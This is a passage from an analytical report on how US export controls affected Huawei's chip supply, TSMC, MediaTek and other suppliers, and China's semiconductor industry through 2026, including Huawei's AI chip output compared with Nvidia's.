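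Nikkei then amended its article to add that MediaTek had not accepted any orders from Huawei, according to Apple Daily's *MediaTek denies helping Huawei circumvent US sanctions* (2020). Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Nikkei's report of 22 May, which described MediaTek as an existing supplier. The addition probably referred only to orders under the alleged arrangement.

Much of the dispute may have arisen because the term "TSMC chips" was ambiguous. TSMC makes many of MediaTek's processors, so a phone maker that buys one is in a sense buying a TSMC chip through MediaTek. Selling Huawei such a processor was still legal in June 2020, but passing on chips designed by HiSilicon would have evaded the May rule.

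The accusation also got stronger as other outlets repeated it. In Gizchina's *Huawei is negotiating with MediaTek to buy chips produced by TSMC*, the summary closest to the original, Huawei was only discussing purchases through MediaTek. By 3 June, the accusation in Android Headlines' *MediaTek Will Not Illegally Supply TSMC Chips To Huawei* (2020) was that MediaTek bought chips from TSMC and put its own label on them. MediaTek replied that all its phone chips were standard products and that no customer got special treatment, which best answers the relabeling accusation.

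There is no good basis for linking the story to Cheng or Li. None of the outlets that covered the dispute names a reporter. Gizchina attributes the story to Nikkei Asian Review, while Android Headlines and Gizmochina mention only a Japanese news agency. Nikkei Asia's (2020) list of its articles from that week includes the 28 May stockpile story but nothing on MediaTek and TSMC for 1 or 2 June. The original may have run in Nikkei's Japanese-language newspaper, since it also seems to have discussed the effects on Sony and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia. This is only a guess, and Nikkei could have removed an English version from the list.

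### How well did the stock protect Huawei?

In September 2020, Guo said Huawei had "sufficient" inventory for its communications equipment but was still looking for supplies for its phones.

The 2020 results show the same split. Xu (2021), in *Moving Forward Through Times of Uncertainty*, confirmed that Huawei's strategy for the year had been "to stockpile in bulk". Revenue from telecoms carriers rose by 0.2% and revenue from other business customers by 23%. Smartphone revenue fell, but 65% growth in other consumer devices, such as tablets and watches, kept the consumer division growing slightly. The flat carrier revenue shows that Huawei could still deliver equipment, but it doesn't prove that the stock saved the business, because China was also building 5G networks very quickly.

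Huawei's operating cash flow fell 61.5%, from 91.4 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.2 billion in 2020. In *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, Barrett (2021) attributes the drop to the rush to buy chips. The title is fair for phones but too harsh for network equipment. Xu also blamed the US sanctions for panic buying around the world, saying that some Chinese companies that had never stockpiled before now held enough parts for three to six months or longer. He was partly right, but Huawei was itself a very large stockpiler, and the pandemic had also increased demand for chips.

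Stockpiling chips could not solve all of Huawei's phone problems. Google had withdrawn its Android services from new models in 2019, which made them much less attractive outside China. International shipments were down 41% in the last quarter of 2020. Huawei was also short of chips. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, said in August 2020 that it would stop developing its flagship phone processors, Barrett (2020) reported in *The U.S. wanted to starve Huawei of chips. It's working*. In March 2021, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected Huawei's chip stock to run out in the first half of that year, although the company could stretch it a little because it had sold Honor the previous November.

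In February 2021, Nikkei Asia's *Huawei to more than halve smartphone output in 2021* reported that Huawei had told suppliers it would order parts for 70 to 80 million phones that year, all of them 4G models. Some suppliers thought the number could fall to nearly 50 million. Nikkei described the range as a decline of more than 60% from the 189 million phones Huawei shipped in 2020, but 80 million would be a decline of about 58%.

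The comparison also overstates the effect of the chip shortage. Huawei owned Honor for most of 2020, so the 189 million included many phones from a brand it no longer owned in 2021. Part of the expected fall came from the sale of Honor, though Huawei had sold it because of the sanctions.

Huawei's phone sales fell in 2021, as Nikkei's sources had expected. *制裁华为谁受益？*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, cites figures from the research firm Canalys for the second quarter. Xiaomi had taken Huawei's former place as the second-largest phone maker, with 17% of the world market, behind Samsung with 19% and ahead of Apple with 14%. Huawei, which was still in the top three in 2020, had dropped out. This supports the forecast of a steep fall, but a quarterly ranking doesn't show whether 80 million or 50 million was closer.

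Huawei used some of its TSMC-made processors in laptops. Taipei Times (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart a new Huawei laptop and found a 5-nanometre TSMC chip assembled and packaged in late 2020. Some observers had thought that the processor came from SMIC, China's largest foundry, and marked a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking. The chip was more than three years old, and the most advanced chips by then used 3-nanometre processes.

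## What did the cutoff do to Taiwan's suppliers, and who replaced them?

TSMC lost Huawei, its second-largest customer, in September 2020 but still grew by about 30% that year, because other companies wanted the factory capacity Huawei had used. MediaTek also lost Huawei as a buyer, but it could sell to the phone makers that took Huawei's customers. Huawei turned to Chinese suppliers and sent engineers to help some of them. Chinese companies have since replaced foreign suppliers of many ordinary parts, but in 2026 they still lagged well behind TSMC in advanced chips.

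In May 2019 the Taiwanese suppliers mostly waited before changing their shipments. Rana (2019), summarising Nikkei's 17 May report for Reuters, wrote that Huawei had asked its top Asian chipmakers to keep delivering. TSMC said it would for the time being, while it assessed the US decision. Innolux, a Taiwanese company that made screens for Huawei, expected some effect but could not tell how large, and left its shipping schedule unchanged. Two American chipmakers, Qualcomm and Qorvo, suspended shipments that day.

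A screen with little American content did not need a licence, so the risk to a company like Innolux was mostly indirect. If Huawei could not get processors, it would build fewer phones and need fewer screens.

### What the $26 billion counted

That indirect risk partly explains why the best-known estimate of the suppliers' exposure was so large. Nikkei Asia's *Huawei ban puts USD 26 billion at risk* appeared in September 2020, just before the savings clause in the August rule expired. The figure came from Akira Minamikawa, a director at the research firm Omdia, who estimated that Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies together sold Huawei 2.8 trillion yen ($26.4 billion) in parts a year.

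Minamikawa's estimate covered everything these companies sold to Huawei, not only the chips that BIS had restricted. It therefore represents the business that would have been in doubt if Huawei's production had stopped altogether. Nikkei warned that the damage could spread to makers of batteries and circuit boards.

Suppliers could lose much less than that. BIS might grant licences, and Sony and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix were both considering applying. Huawei could also keep building some products from its stockpile, and would still need the other parts for them. Suppliers could also find other buyers. Japan Display, which makes liquid crystal panels, was already looking to sell more to Oppo, Xiaomi and Vivo, three of Huawei's Chinese rivals. If a company had $100 million in panel sales to Huawei at risk but could sell $80 million worth to those three instead, it would lose only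 $20 million in sales.

Huawei had also been buying more than it used. Some of the sales in the estimate would have ended anyway once its warehouses were full.

Nikkei wrote in the story that Japanese companies supplied nearly 30% of Huawei's components, which is hard to reconcile with the total. If that meant 30% of the $67 billion that Cheng and her colleagues had given as Huawei's annual procurement, Japan's share would be about $20 billion. That would leave around $6 billion for Taiwan and South Korea together, and Nikkei put TSMC's sales to Huawei at well over $5 billion. The 30% probably refers to a narrower group of parts.

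### How much TSMC had to replace

TSMC's 2019 annual report lists, without naming them, the customers that account for at least 10% of revenue. "Customer B" bought NT$152.9 billion of goods and services that year, 14% of the total. This is almost certainly HiSilicon, since Caixin Global's *Other customers could fill gap left by Huawei, TSMC chief says* (2020) gives the same share for HiSilicon.

At the exchange rates of the time, that was about $5 billion, so Nikkei's "well over $5 billion" was a little high for 2019. Caixin Global also cites an estimate by research firm TrendForce that HiSilicon made up about 20% of TSMC's orders. The estimate need not contradict the accounts, because companies place orders months before the revenue arrives and Huawei was ordering heavily in early 2020.

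The annual report also shows how quickly TSMC had come to depend on this customer:

| TSMC's net revenue | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer B | NT$83.9 billion | NT$152.9 billion | +82% |
| All other customers | NT$947.6 billion | NT$917.1 billion | −3% |
| Total | NT$1,031.5 billion | NT$1,070.0 billion | +4% |

Without Customer B, TSMC's revenue would have fallen in 2019. But Huawei had started stockpiling in late 2018, so some of the 82% increase was probably temporary. The 14% share overstates what Huawei would have kept buying in normal times.

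### How TSMC filled the gap

On the July 2020 call in which it confirmed the cutoff, TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by more than 20% that year in US dollars. According to the transcript from AlphaStreet (2020), the forecast included the effect of the new US rules. TSMC also raised its planned capital spending for the year from $15–16 billion to $16–17 billion. Wang (2020) reported in *TSMC raises capex to US$17bn* that the company expected no problem filling the gap Huawei would leave.

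TSMC's spending plan is better evidence of its confidence than the reassurance. Capital spending pays for factories and machines that a chipmaker uses for years, so TSMC would have had little reason to increase it if the company had expected its most advanced lines to stand idle.

TSMC's forecasts turned out to be too cautious. TSMC (2020) reported third-quarter revenue of $12.1 billion, above its own forecast, and credited stronger demand across all its platforms. It then raised its growth forecast for the year to 30%, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC raises revenue forecast, citing robust 5G demand* (2020). Actual growth was about 31%.

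The full-year result overstates TSMC's recovery, though, because the company could still ship to Huawei for eight and a half months of 2020, and Huawei was buying as much as it could before the deadline. The fourth quarter is a better test because it was the first full quarter without Huawei. HiSilicon had brought in an average of NT$38 billion (about $1.3 billion) a quarter in 2019. TSMC had to replace roughly that much before it could grow, and it still expected fourth-quarter revenue to be higher than the third quarter's.

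TSMC could do this because it can run Apple's wafers through the same equipment as Huawei's, although each design needs its own set of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. Caixin Global had warned that losing HiSilicon would leave a gap in demand for TSMC's 5- and 7-nanometre processes. A month later, TSMC expected strong orders for those processes from customers such as Apple and MediaTek (Patterson, 2020, *TSMC Raises Capital Expenditure Plan on Improved Outlook*).

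TSMC was also partly protected against a drop in Huawei's phone sales, because people who decided against a Huawei phone usually bought another brand, and TSMC often made the processor in that phone too.

It is difficult to say how much of this would have happened without the pandemic. In a forum post on TSMC's July results, Nenni (2020) listed lockdown demand for computers and gaming equipment among the causes of growth, along with 5G networks and Apple's coming products. TSMC also told investors that companies in the supply chain were working to secure their supplies, which tends to mean larger orders. The sanctions had made some of those companies nervous, so the sanctions may have created part of the demand that replaced Huawei's.

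The cost to TSMC depends mainly on whether it had spare capacity. If its advanced lines were full, each wafer for Huawei would have displaced one for another customer, and the ban cost TSMC very little. If they weren't, it could have lost up to $5 billion a year in sales. The worldwide chip shortage that followed suggests that capacity was tight, so the ban probably cost TSMC little. In a weaker market, TSMC might have needed much longer to find other buyers.

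### MediaTek and the smaller suppliers

MediaTek had less to lose than TSMC, since Nikkei put its yearly sales to Huawei at nearly $500 million, no more than a tenth of TSMC's. MediaTek told Nikkei that it had applied for a US licence to keep supplying Huawei, but Kana Itabashi, a Japanese expert on international trade law, thought permission would "probably be difficult" to get without special circumstances.

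MediaTek also had more to gain from Huawei's decline than TSMC did. Most Huawei phones had used HiSilicon's processors rather than MediaTek's. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo bought most of their processors from outside suppliers, chiefly MediaTek and Qualcomm, so each customer who switched from Huawei to one of those brands gave MediaTek a chance to sell a chip.

The strong orders that TSMC expected from MediaTek in July 2020 fit this account but do not prove it. BIS had not yet restricted standard chips, and Huawei had been discussing large purchases from MediaTek since May, so some of those orders may have been meant for Huawei.

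The effect on smaller suppliers is harder to assess, and Innolux gave no figure for its exposure. TSMC had something scarce to sell, and other phone makers were competing for MediaTek's chips, but makers of ordinary screens, casings or circuit boards had to find new buyers while competing with a growing number of Chinese companies. Huawei bought from some of those companies and helped others improve.

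### Nikkei's reports on Huawei's new suppliers

For several years, Nikkei followed Huawei's search for domestic suppliers. In September 2022, Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei was working with other blacklisted companies and had redesigned some of its core chips for older production technology, which was easier to find in China. On 30 November it published a longer investigation, *China's chip industry fights to survive U.S. tech crackdown*. Nikkei Asia's summary said Huawei was leading the way in "stealthily building a domestic semiconductor supply chain".

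One of the partners was Fujian Jinhua, also known as JHICC, a memory chipmaker that the US had blacklisted. DIGITIMES's *China-based Huawei's worldwide reach* summarizes Nikkei's 2022 finding that the plant was being refitted to make logic chips, the kind that process data, for Huawei. By 2026 Nikkei was describing a somewhat different role for JHICC, as a place where Chinese companies tested new chipmaking equipment and materials.

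*Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, by Cheng, Li and their colleague Shunsuke Tabeta, is the most detailed account. Nikkei Asia published it on 18 December 2024. Its main example is SJ Semiconductor, a little-known company in the eastern city of Jiangyin. Huawei engineers arrived there in 2022 to improve the company's advanced packaging, which makes dies and memory operate almost as one chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the industry standard for AI processors.

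An executive with knowledge of the matter said HiSilicon sent an "elite task force" to adapt SJ's technology to Huawei's AI chips. Other sources told Nikkei that two years later SJ offered a viable alternative to CoWoS, with a peak capacity about a tenth of TSMC's. The sources gave no figures for cost or for the share of packages that worked, and Huawei and SJ did not respond to Nikkei's questions. Another executive told Nikkei that progress was easier in packaging than in advanced chipmaking.

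Huawei gave similar help to two other companies:

- **SiEn**, a chipmaker in Shandong province, built two more plants in two years and began test production of 14-nanometre chips. It hoped to reach 7 nanometres.
- **SwaySure**, a memory maker in Shenzhen, developed technology similar to that of Nanya, a Taiwanese company and the world's fourth-largest supplier of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. It was also exploring high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI processors need.

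Industry managers told Nikkei that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel and the American equipment makers Applied Materials and KLA. Huawei sent them to its production partners, where they sat in on technical meetings and advised on production problems. Their help may have been as valuable to the partners as Huawei's orders, because Huawei could pass on what it had learned in its years as a demanding customer of the world's best suppliers.

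Huawei has also invested in more than 60 Chinese chip-related companies since 2019, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Invests in 60+ Chinese Chip Firms* (2025), which summarises another Nikkei report. It made many of those investments through Hubble, a fund it set up in 2019.

### Which foreign suppliers lost out?

According to the December 2024 story, Chinese companies had become competitive in chip substrates (the small boards that connect a chip to a device), circuit boards, displays, batteries, camera lenses, metal casings and final assembly. Many had overtaken market leaders from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In radio-frequency chips, which let a phone send and receive signals, Chinese makers had largely displaced American and Japanese ones in China. Prices fell sharply in some segments. Industry executives told Nikkei that the price of a vapour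 chamber, a part that cools expensive phones and laptops, had dropped from $12 to $2 within a year.

For Taiwan, this competition may matter more in the long run than the orders lost in 2020. The $26 billion estimate covered only sales to Huawei, but a lens maker that falls behind a Chinese rival can also lose orders from Xiaomi or Apple.

But the US sanctions did not cause all of it. Most of these parts were never a main target of the controls, and Chinese makers of liquid crystal displays had been expanding with state support long before 2019. By 2024 they held more than 70% of the world market. The sanctions' effect is clearest where Huawei itself moved orders or sent engineers, as at SJ.

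### Did the sanctions build up China's chip industry?

In mid-2026 Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said he was "grateful to the US" for enabling China's chip industry to grow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*. Xu has an interest in persuading Washington that its sanctions backfired, but independent observers have made a milder version of his argument. Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's technology industry, considers the use of the Entity List against Huawei a turning point, after which China put much more emphasis on domestic alternatives throughout the chip supply chain.

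A former TSMC executive told Nikkei that chipmakers improve by making chips, and that SMIC gained experience on orders that would otherwise have gone to TSMC. Before 2020, Huawei had no good commercial reason to give its best designs to a weaker factory.

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, puts more weight on Chinese policy. In GBH's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip industry* (2025), he points out that Beijing had been trying to build its own chip industry for over a decade, and that in 2025 it was telling Chinese companies not to buy certain American chips even when they could.

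These views are compatible. The government supplied money and direction before 2019 and would have continued without the sanctions. The sanctions added Huawei's orders and expertise, and later those of other Chinese designers. One executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei in 2026 that such companies used to choose TSMC or Samsung by default but had all turned to domestic manufacturers.

SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with N+3, an improved 7-nanometre process meant to perform like a 5-nanometre one, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) reported that TechInsights took the chip apart and said it showed China's most advanced domestic chip manufacturing to date.

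Quantity is the bigger problem. In the February 2026 story, Nikkei's sources put China's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC doubted that China could expand so quickly under the restrictions on tools. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print its finest patterns, so it has to use older ones. Martijn Rasser of the research firm Datenna told Nikkei in 2024 that making chips this way was not economical because too few of them worked.

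### How far behind was Huawei in 2026?

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Together, these differences mean Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

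Memory is another limit. In a longer report, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expected this gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grew, which is why SwaySure's work on HBM matters. But Nvidia would also get more computing power out of each gigabyte.

Huawei's main hope of catching up with TSMC is a design method called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits instead of shrinking them. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to make 1.4-nanometre chips this way by 2031, without extreme ultraviolet machines. TSMC plans to mass-produce chips of that class in 2028, so Huawei will be three years behind even if it keeps to its schedule. Huawei planned to use LogicFolding in phone processors from autumn 2026, but Somala and Bye don't expect it in the Ascend line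 until 2030.

For now, Huawei cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand even in China. It shelved plans to sell them abroad in September 2026 for this reason, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top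 of the range.

Horinger is also weaker evidence of Chinese chipmaking than it looks. Cottier and Bye believe it runs on Ascend 910B and 910C processors, the models that used the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts that supply at more than 2.9 million dies and says Huawei relied on it through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C, which contains two dies, and 600,000 of the 910B by March 2026. Those would have needed about 2.4 million dies. The comparison is rough, because SMIC certainly made some of these dies and the two estimates come from different firms. But TSMC probably made a large share of the chips in Huawei's flagship data centre, even though it had stopped supplying the company years earlier.
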